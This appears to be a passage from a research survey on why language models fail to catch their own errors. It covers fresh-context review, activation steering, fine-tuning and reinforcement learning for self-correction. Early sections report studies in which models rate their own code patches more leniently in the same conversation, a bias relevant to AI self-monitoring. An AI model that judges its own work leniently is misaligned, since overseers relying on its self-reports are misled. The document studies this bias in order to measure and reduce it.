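In an online discussion of the self-attribution study, one reader asked whether the effect could come from the rated content appearing twice in the conversation, or from the process that led up to it. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, because in the published next-turn prompts for code correctness, the user asks for a rating of "the above patch" without pasting it again. The lead-up is harder to rule out, because a model that still has its earlier work in the conversation may also have whatever caused its mistake, such as the misleading maintainer comments in the code-risk test. A test could keep the full history and move only the patch into a user's message.

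Gabriel Wu, who works on AI alignment, asked whether a model goes easier on its own work than on other models' work. He was particularly interested in the next-turn format, which his team uses for trained confessions. He suggested taking two models and comparing their average suspicion of each other's work with their average suspicion of their own. Each model appears once as a judge and once as an author in each average, so neither a strict judge nor a careless author can create a difference alone.

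The researchers responded with the ratings for every pair of models. Models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others' in a fresh context, but they were more lenient in the next-turn format, and Wu took this as a clear yes to his question. He was puzzled, though, that nearly all the judges rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how informative the ratings were. His doubt is reasonable, and it makes the baseline AUROC of 0.99 somewhat surprising.

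Khullar and colleagues also point out that their prompts and datasets are simple. They did not test long agent sessions with many steps, or sessions in which software shortens the history to save space. They had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions on their own initiative. In the same-turn tests, the patches came from runs in which the model had not been asked for a rating, so the text was not perfectly on-policy. They think this may have made the measured bias smaller than it would be in real use.

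## Fresh-context review and tests on genuine mistakes

The self-attribution study got its most accurate ratings in a fresh context, which suggests a simple remedy of having the model write in one conversation and look for mistakes in another. But most experiments so far used planted errors, and a fresh context may not be enough for a model to catch its genuine ones. The two main tests on genuine errors gave very different results. Models recognised 37 to 97% of their own false claims in one test, depending on the model and task, but caught only 4 to 11% of their own errors in the other.

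### False claims in support of a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote yes-or-no questions that a model can't work out in one step but tends to answer in its first word. ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time, and GPT-4 95.7%. The model then has to justify that answer. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers call this a snowballed hallucination, a false claim that supports an earlier mistake and that the model recognises as false when asked about it alone.

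They used three sets of 500 questions:

- whether a given number is prime, where the answer is always yes and a wrong answer comes with a false factor
- whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, where the answer is always no and a wrong answer names a senator
- whether a list of 12 one-way flights contains a route between two cities, where the answer is always no and a wrong answer includes an impossible connection

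After each wrong answer, researchers extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session, with questions such as "Is 9791 divisible by 13?"

| Model | Task | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Flights | 410 | 396 (96.6%) |
| ChatGPT | Primes | 339 | 125 (36.9%) |
| ChatGPT | Senators | 153 | 98 (64.1%) |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 442 | 417 (94.3%) |
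| GPT-4 | Primes | 374 | 346 (92.5%) |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 435 | 323 (74.3%) |

The published averages are 67.4% for ChatGPT and 87.0% for GPT-4. The ChatGPT average uses 68.6% for senators, which doesn't match the paper's count of 98 out of 153. Using the count instead gives an average of 65.9%.

The prime-number results may overstate the models' ability to recognize their mistakes. Every number in that set is prime, so "no" is the right answer to every question about divisibility, and a model that tended to say no would score well without doing any arithmetic. The models were also shown the one wrong claim in the new session, so they didn't have to find it themselves, which is much of a reviewer's work.

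Telling the models to think step by step cut the error rate from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. Reasoning models avoid answering too early, so this problem is now mostly in the past. But GPT-4 still made 58 errors when it reasoned first, and it recognised the false claim in 55 of them, so answering too early was not the only reason it wrote claims it could recognise as false.

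False claims also cluster in longer answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The title makes this sound worse than it is, because both rates fell over the same range. The rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that the rate after an unsupported one fell from about 80% to 50%. The clustering doesn't show whether the models would have recognised the later claims as false.

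### Errors in whole solutions

Tsui tested three small open models on their own genuine errors. He took whole faulty answers from two published collections: ProcessBench, which contains maths solutions, and RewardBench 2, which contains answers to factual and maths questions. He then put each answer in a user's message to the model that had written it.

| Model | Source | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
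| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2, factual | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, factual | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, maths | 138 | 4.3% |

This test can't give a figure comparable to the 64.5% blind spot for planted errors. The models had already failed to correct these errors in their own turn, so their accuracy there is zero by definition. The formula would therefore return 100% for any model that caught even one of the errors in the user's message.

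Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. They may have been able to catch more, since nobody asked them to check anything. A model that spotted the wrong step but couldn't finish the problem also got no credit, because only the final answer counted. The "Wait" results for planted errors also showed that models can correct some errors that a user's message doesn't prompt them to correct. The rates also depended on difficulty, rising to between 10.5 and 12.5% when Tsui left out the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

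Some of the catches may be luck, though. A model that gets a problem wrong once will sometimes get it right on another attempt, even without noticing the earlier mistake. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask the same question again without the faulty solution and compare the success rates. Luck could matter here because 4.3% of 138 errors is only six.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were much stronger than models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang's team also asked directly about one isolated claim, whereas Tsui's models received a full solution and no request to check it. Looking up a flight in a list of 12 is also much easier than repairing a competition maths solution. ChatGPT's results suggest that the task matters a lot, as it recognised 96.6% of its false claims about flights but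 only 36.9% of its false claims about factors.

Whether a model answers before or after reasoning may also matter. A model that answers "No" before doing any work can then make false claims about sums it is able to do. When a model works step by step, its remaining errors are more likely to come from steps it can't do at all. But GPT-4's result of 55 out of 58 suggests that order alone explains little of the gap. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same errors.

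### Reviewing a text in a new conversation

Developers usually want a model to review a whole document or program rather than answer a question about one claim. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared ways of doing this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each of these 30 texts then received five planted errors, 150 in total. In one function, for example, the altered code counted Saturdays as business days.

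Claude reviewed every text under four conditions. A program matched the problems it reported to the planted errors by their location, keywords and type.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with the request | The text and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
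| Same session, second review | The full history and the earlier review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A reviewer that flagged every line would find all the errors, but most of its reports would be wrong, so its F1 would be low. Song calculated F1 for each text and then averaged the scores, so the values in the table differ slightly from F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

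The fresh review and the single same-session review both found about 1.4 of the five planted errors per text. The fresh review scored slightly higher because it reported fewer other problems, 3.1 per text compared with 4.2. Some of those other problems may have been real flaws Claude had introduced when writing the text, but the scoring counted them all as false positives.

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that fresh review beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. Song withdrew most of this in the second version. The original statistical tests had covered only the first of three runs, in which fresh review scored 37.2% and a single same-session review scored 25.7%. In the next run, the same-session review led by 28.6% to 25.0%. Averaged over the runs, the difference between the two methods is not significant (p = 0.26).

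That average leaves out the third run of the single same-session review. Song found that 92% of the problem descriptions from that run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so no one could confirm that they were unedited model output. Excluding the run changes the conclusion, because the advantage of fresh review would be significant with it included (p = 0.043). Song acknowledges that the other runs lack raw model output and are unverified.

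The advantage over a second same-session review did remain significant (p = 0.004), but its cause is unclear. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the texts, and the fresh ones were in English. Using English could have helped the fresh reviews if Claude reasons better in it, or hurt them, because the matching program compared their keywords with Korean descriptions. A reviewer that can see an earlier review may also avoid repeating it, which would lower the second review's score even if the two reviews together found more errors. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next.

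### What a fresh context changes

Song attributes the benefit of a new session to the reviewer not seeing how the output was produced. But opening a new conversation changes at least four things at once, any of which could affect what the reviewer finds.

Fresh-context review changes the authorship cues, because the text moves from the model's turn to a user's message, usually with no author named. The text keeps its style, so any effect of the model's familiarity with that style should remain.

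Fresh-context review also makes the input much shorter. Song estimates that a typical production session exceeds 50,000 tokens, while a fresh review needs about 5,000. Models tend to use long inputs less reliably, so shortening the input could help even if the discarded text had nothing to do with the error.

A fresh context also removes the earlier reasoning, along with any misreading or misleading instruction that led to the mistake. This can hurt, because a reviewer that doesn't know what the user asked for can't tell whether the text provides it. Song's results show little sign of this problem, since fresh reviews that included the original prompt scored lower than those without it, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

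Finally, the wording of the request tends to change. Zhang and colleagues turned a long explanation into a question about a single number or flight, and in Song's experiment even the language of the review changed.

An experimenter could separate the effects of authorship cues, context length and earlier reasoning by changing one at a time. Pasting the whole conversation into a user's message would change the authorship cues but keep the length and the earlier reasoning. Adding unrelated text to a fresh review would restore only the length. The request to review would have to stay the same throughout.

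### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

A model might also resist correcting its own text even after someone points out what is wrong. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with drafts the models had written themselves. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They kept the drafts that broke an instruction and found a small edit to fix each one. The program, rather than a model, confirmed that each edit fixed the violation without breaking anything else.

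The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family judged the same edit in a fresh context, where the prompt called the text "a draft response". Each model decided three times.

GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the drafts, and the main experiment covered 85 of them. These models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, while the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so if anything the models that wrote the drafts accepted corrections more readily. In a smaller pilot with 27 drafts, both groups accepted 84.0% of edits.

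This comparison is limited because the fresh judge was always a different model. The four authors each rejected between 13.7 and 17.5% of the edits to their own drafts, while the fresh judges' rejection rates ranged from 8.8 to 43.6%. Llama rejected 15.4% of the edits to its drafts and other models rejected 43.6% of the same edits, a gap that probably reflects those judges more than Llama. Strict judges could have masked some of the authors' resistance to edits of their own drafts. Guey and Bougault therefore claim only that self-preference is weak or absent here, and caution that they could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points.

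In 38 of the 39 cases where an author rejected an edit, its stated reason was a flaw in the edit, and in the other it was a preference for the original. Some of these rejections were reasonable. For example, one edit added a required name but broke a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the checking program doesn't test.

This result is compatible with the inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues found. Their models had to judge the quality of a patch unaided, whereas the models here saw a specific correction. A model could overlook a fault in its own draft and still accept a fix when offered one. The four models are also old now. Guey and Bougault deliberately chose mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few errors on IFEval.

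### Newer tests on genuine errors

Stronger models can repair a good share of their own failed programs in a fresh context. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 attempted 116 medium and hard programming problems, then each reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and a "submitted solution" with no author named, could not run code, and had to return a final program.

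| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |

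GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own failures, far above the rates for Tsui's small models. It may have done so partly by solving the problems again, since the reviewer had to return a complete program. The 89.7% pass rate after Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts also suggests re-solving, since it is close to the 91.4% Claude achieves alone. Xiang and colleagues did not include a review in the original conversation, so we can't tell from their results whether the fresh context helped.

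A fresh context helped much less on larger software projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same code, with a new conversation for each request. Each agent therefore saw its earlier work without the conversations that produced it, and was not told whether that work was correct. Of the hidden tests that failed at some point, the agents later got only 14 to 33% to pass.

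They also asked models directly whether a finished piece of code was correct, without naming its author. The verdicts were right only 53% of the time, even though the five models tested across their follow-up experiments include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the self-attribution study, by contrast, fresh-context ratings were nearly perfect. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents that wrote this code had tested it before submitting it, so the remaining mistakes were ones their tests had missed.

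Agents repaired more of their mistakes when they learned that something was wrong. After a message saying only that verification had failed, they repaired a tenth to a third. When the message named the failing test, they repaired a quarter to a half in one attempt.

Other recent work finds that detecting a genuine error often isn't enough to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones on MalAlgoQA, a set of questions with definite answers, but accuracy still fell slightly for all four models with reported scores. When the correct answers guided the revision, accuracy rose by only 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points, a net gain equal to a tenth to a third of the original errors.

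Self-review can also produce many false alarms. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one step answers a question, another reviews the answer and the first revises it. Using the same model for both steps caught more errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. In 15 of 18 false alarms, the revision returned the same correct answer. In the other three, the model changed its answer to a wrong one.

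Closely related models can differ sharply in how many errors they fix and introduce when reviewing their own answers. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations still held when the simulator behind them contained errors, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

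## Changing the model itself through its activations and training data

The experiments described so far changed what a model reads. Researchers can also change the model itself, either by altering its internal activity while it processes an error or by training it further. Both approaches make models correct many more of the errors planted in their own turn. It is less clear whether they explain the blind spot or help with genuine errors.

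### Steering with the difference between two conditions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and the next layer adds to these numbers. Activation steering means changing them while the model runs. If two situations produce consistently different activations, an experimenter can add or subtract the difference and test whether the model then behaves as it does in the other situation.

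Tsui applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in four steps:

1. He ran the model on each GSM8K-SC item twice, with the error in the model's turn and then in the user's message, and recorded the activation at the last token of the error.
2. He subtracted the external activation from the internal one for each item and averaged the results: *d* = average of (*h*internal − *h*external).
3. He put an error in the model's turn and, at its last token, subtracted a multiple of *d* from the activation at layer 13, a layer he chose by tuning.
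4. He let the model continue and checked its final answer.

Both versions of an item contain the same question and the same error, so most of what is specific to the problem should cancel out in the average. Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of it should make the model's internal state more like its state when a user made the mistake. This multiple is the steering strength.

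He also ran two controls. One pushed the activation by the same amount in a random direction, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The other reversed *d*, which should make correction rarer. The table shows accuracy at strength 3, in percent.

| Model | Dataset | Internal error, no steering | Steered | Random direction | Reversed direction | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
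| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 57.6 |

The clearest result came from Llama on GSM8K-SC, where steering raised the number of corrected errors from about 25 to about 339 out of 1,313. The random push changed nothing, and the reversed direction eliminated correction. The same direction also worked on Llama's other two datasets, although Tsui had computed it only from GSM8K-SC. This is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a feature of grade-school maths problems.

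Steering still closed only part of the gap to the external accuracy. On GSM8K-SC, it closed about 38% of the gap for Llama and about 18% for Qwen. Qwen needed stronger steering, and at strength 5 its accuracy reached 60.8%, closing 59% of the gap.

The results on SCLI5, the set of trivial errors, are harder to interpret. Steering beat the random control by 48.6 points for Llama, but 13.6 of those points came from the random push stopping the model from correcting anything. The gain over no steering was 35.0 points. For Qwen, the reversed direction did slightly better than the real one, and at strength 5 it reached 72.4%, higher than the external accuracy. Tsui points out that Qwen's blind spot on these items is only 18%, so there was little room for an effect. That explains the real direction's small gain but not why the reversed direction helped.

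Too strong a push can also lower accuracy, as when Llama's score on SCLI5 fell from 48.6% to 27.3% at strength 5. The model sometimes wrote an assistant header before correcting the error, as if a user's message had just ended.

That odd behaviour is a clue to what *d* contains. In the external condition, the last token of the error also ends the user's message, and the model is about to start a new turn. If the model's activations reflect this, the average will include it along with any information about who wrote the text. So steering may work partly by making the model act as if its turn has ended and a reply is due. Tsui's main comparison has the same confound.

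### A different route for "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after an error also removes much of the blind spot, so it might work by shifting the model's activations along the same direction. Tsui tested this by measuring how far "Wait" moved the layer-13 activations along *d*. The shift was equivalent to a steering strength of only 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, whereas steering needed a strength of 2 or 3 to have much effect.

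Yet "Wait" worked better than steering. On PRM800K-SC it raised Llama's accuracy to 19.4% and Qwen's to 44.2%, compared with 13.4% and 20.5% for steering at strength 3. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms can activate correction. He suggests that "Wait" relies on associations from pretraining, since in ordinary text the word often comes just before someone reconsiders.

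The measurement supports this for layer 13, but "Wait" is an extra token that every later token can attend to. It could cause a similar change of state in later layers or a few words further on, where this measurement would miss it. Tsui could test whether the two interventions are independent by applying them together. If they are, their effects should roughly add up until accuracy reaches its ceiling.

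### How often training data contains a correction

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. Tsui counted the correction markers "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" in eight datasets of such replies.

In five ordinary datasets, the median example had no markers, and even at the 99th percentile there were only two. In two datasets of working written by reasoning models, the median was far higher, at 30 markers per example in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3. An eighth dataset, s1K-1.1, doesn't fit the pattern well, because its median was also zero even though it comes from work on getting models to reason for longer.

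Tsui attributes the blind spot to people writing and preferring polished answers. People delete the mistakes they make while drafting a reply, so the finished text shows neither the mistakes nor the corrections. Text like this gives a model few examples of an assistant making a mistake and then taking it back. Datasets written by other models have the same pattern because those models learned from human examples.

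The counts overstate the contrast because they are totals per example, and reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary replies. A rate per thousand words would be a fairer comparison.

A bigger problem is that these counts don't explain why models correct users but fail to correct themselves. Ordinary datasets contain few markers anywhere, including in replies to users who have made a mistake, and a general shortage by itself would only explain why models rarely correct anyone. To explain the asymmetry, Tsui would need to count the two kinds of correction separately and show that replies correcting the user are much more common than replies correcting themselves, which seems likely.

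### Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples

If the blind spot comes from missing training examples, adding some should reduce it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B twice through a set of 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts. He used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

The next table compares the original model, the fine-tuned one, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the last one by training the same underlying Llama model on 600,000 reasoning examples that contain errors and corrections. All figures are percentages.

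| Model | Dataset | External accuracy | Internal accuracy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SCLI5 | 79.7 | 13.6 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K-SC | 65.2 | 1.9 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM800K-SC | 18.1 | 2.0 | 88.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 5,306 examples | SCLI5 | 67.8 | 61.9 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 5,306 examples | GSM8K-SC | 55.6 | 36.3 | 34.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 5,306 examples | PRM800K-SC | 29.5 | 23.2 | 21.2 |
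| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SCLI5 | 90.6 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K-SC | 69.2 | 59.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | PRM800K-SC | 49.1 | 48.9 | 0.5 |

Part of the 76.0% comes from the model getting worse at correcting users. After fine-tuning, external accuracy fell by about 12 points on SCLI5 and 10 points on GSM8K-SC, which shrinks the measured blind spot even without any improvement in self-correction. If external accuracy had not changed, the blind spots on those two sets would have been 22% and 44% instead of 9% and 35%. That would still be a very large improvement, because internal accuracy also rose.

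More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, because Tsui kept only those of up to 1,024 tokens and mathematical working tends to run longer. The model still improved on mathematical errors, so it probably learned a habit of rechecking from the examples rather than any maths. Tsui concludes from a control run on the same data that the error-correction content accounts for a large share of the reduction. But the solutions in that run still ruled out wrong multiple-choice options one after another, which is a form of trial and correction.

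A larger distilled model, based on Llama-3.3-70B, had a blind spot of 11.3% on SCLI5 and slightly negative blind spots on the other two sets. The average reduction in blind spot across both distilled models was 84.1%. On the task of tracking swapped objects, the blind spot was 86.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.4% for its distilled version.

The smaller distilled model did worst on the easiest errors, those in SCLI5, where its blind spot was 49.0%. It had almost none on the hardest set. This may be because its training examples resemble worked maths problems rather than the one-line answers in SCLI5.

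### Reasoning models

Reasoning models as a group have a small blind spot on Tsui's benchmark, and some have a negative one. Many begin with a correction marker when they continue from a planted error. QwQ-32B, for example, started with "Wait" in 38 to 77% of cases, depending on the dataset. But a marker isn't essential, since Qwen3-14B with reasoning on started every continuation on SCLI5 with "In".

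Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy on internal errors with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%. In five of the six pairs of models Tsui compared, "Wait" brought the ordinary version to within three points of the reasoning version. The exception was Qwen3-32B, where the reasoning version scored ten points higher.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested corrected some planted errors, including models whose developers had not advertised training for self-correction. One model wrote that the problem gave the discount as 30%, not 50%, and recalculated. This seems at first to disagree with Tsui, but the paper also reports that every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost meaningful accuracy when its reasoning contained a planted error.

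These results are compatible with Tsui's because the comparisons differ. Tsui compares an error in the model's turn with the same error in the user's message, whereas the loss of accuracy here is measured against reasoning with no planted error. If an error harmed a model equally in both places, the model would have no blind spot but would still lose accuracy. Some of the loss may also have little to do with the error, since QwQ did worse when it had to continue from text in an unfamiliar format. This suggests that its training tied its reasoning ability to its own writing style.

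### A cure that may not identify the cause

The fine-tuning result shows that training data can remove most of the blind spot. Tsui describes this as causal evidence that the blind spot comes from the composition of the training data, but a fix can work without supplying what was missing. Adding "Wait" also removes most of the blind spot, and that doesn't show that a lack of that word in users' prompts caused it.

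Fine-tuning on long reasoning also changes several things at once. It makes the model more likely to keep writing after it has reached an answer, which alone would give it more chances to correct a planted error. Tsui doesn't report whether fine-tuning changed the conversational-role direction, although he expects the training to affect both that mechanism and the one behind "Wait".

The Qwen3 models have learned from a great deal of reasoning that contains corrections, but they still have a large blind spot when reasoning is turned off. Exposure to corrections is therefore not enough to remove the blind spot in every setting. Tsui thinks the chat template puts the model into one of two modes, each with its own learned habits. If so, the data's effect depends on the situations in which a model learns to correct itself, which a total count of markers doesn't measure.

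A stronger test of the cause would post-train two copies of a pretrained model on the same conversations, except for some of the assistant's replies. In the first copy's data, those replies would contain mistakes that the assistant then corrects. In the second copy's data, they would be equally long but contain no mistakes. If only the second copy developed a large blind spot, the missing corrections would be the most likely cause.

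### Rewarding a better second attempt

Reinforcement learning can also teach self-correction. The model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential method of this kind, SCoRe. It trains a model to answer a problem and then revise its answer after being told there might be an error. The checker uses the correct answers during training, but the model gets no such help in the final test, so this is intrinsic self-correction.

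They first tried supervised fine-tuning, using revisions that Gemini 1.5 Flash had produced on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the results, with the last two columns given as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions only | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
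| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers. Fine-tuning mostly taught it to leave its answers alone. In the last row, it never made a right answer wrong or corrected a wrong one.

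Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why supervised training falls short. First, the model can get a good score by improving its first answer and then barely changing it, which they call behaviour collapse. Second, the mistakes in the training data differ from those the model makes later. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own current answers.

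SCoRe is meant to address both problems. The model always trains on its own current answers, so the mistakes are on-policy. In the first of two training stages, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answer close to what it would have given before training. The penalty prevents the model from improving only its first attempt. In the second stage, both attempts receive a reward for being right, and the second receives a bonus for improving on the first, so correcting a wrong answer brings a larger reward than repeating a right one.

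In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1. When revising, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, got a product of 24, and correctly answered 3.

Kumar and colleagues report an improvement in self-correction of 15.6 percentage points on MATH and 9.1 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The MATH figure compares how much revising changed the trained model's accuracy with how much it changed the original's, which fell by 11.2 points. So roughly 11 of the 15.6 points would come from revision no longer lowering accuracy, and the trained model's second attempt would score about 4 points higher than its first. This was still an advance, since most earlier attempts at self-correction had found little or no gain without outside information.

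SCoRe was tested on models that are now several generations old, and asking a model to revise its answer in a separate request has become less important. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward for the final answer alone. A mistake in the working doesn't lower the reward if the model recovers from it, so training favors correction within a single reply.

### Why planted errors make poor training data

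Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so training on planted errors would be a convenient alternative. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

One copy of each model was trained only on correct working. For another copy, a fifth of the training examples contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. Training rewarded the model for producing that phrase and the right step, but not the wrong step, so that it wouldn't learn to make mistakes.

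They then stopped a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. The models recognised most planted errors, but usually far fewer of the genuine errors made by the copy trained on correct working. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors on Sudoku but 8% of genuine ones, and Gemma 3 recognised 83% and 20% on multiplication. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the genuine errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a genuine error, it repeated the same wrong step, sometimes right after identifying the mistake.

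The planted errors in multiplication were realistic, because Wu and colleagues based them on the models' own mistakes. When they drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 genuine ones, the exact genuine error turned up at least 95% of the time. But the planted errors lacked the right context. A genuine error occurs where the model treats the wrong step as likely, and whatever made it likely is still there when the model checks it. A planted error of the same form may appear where the model would never have made it.

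This matters for interpreting Tsui's fine-tuning. His training examples came from reasoning models that were presumably correcting their own mistakes, so the examples were more natural than the planted errors here. But they were still off-policy for Llama, and he tested the fine-tuned model on planted errors. We therefore can't tell from the 76.0% reduction how many more of its own errors the model would catch.

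Wu and colleagues' own test is also not fully on-policy, because the genuine errors came from a sibling of the tested model. Their models were tiny by current standards, but Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much larger model, so it is less likely to be specific to small models.

More recent work tries to teach correction at the exact step where a mistake occurs. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the model first goes through reinforcement learning that gives feedback on individual steps. It then trains on pairs of possible continuations after a wrong step. One continuation, *c*, corrects the step, and the other, *s*, carries on as if nothing had happened. For each pair the loss is

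−log σ( *β* [ log( π(*c*) / π₀(*c*) ) − log( π(*s*) / π₀(*s*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model currently gives to a continuation, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to the uncorrected continuation. The wrong step appears only as context, so training does not reward the model for producing it. This addresses almost exactly Tsui's internal condition, where a model has just written an error and has to choose what comes next.

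### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a general explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat generation as a chain of internal states, with one state *h* for each token:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier tokens)

At each step, a matrix describes how a small disturbance in one state changes the next. Multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix *F* for the whole output. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying *F* repeatedly makes any disturbance fade if ρ is below 1, and makes at least one kind of disturbance grow if ρ is above 1.

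They assume that the update is differentiable, that there is a limit to how much a single step can amplify a disturbance, and that *F* has only one largest eigenvalue. Under these assumptions, they claim as their main theorem that a model has a self-correction blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. They reason that a growing error distorts the model's later predictions so much that the error no longer looks wrong.

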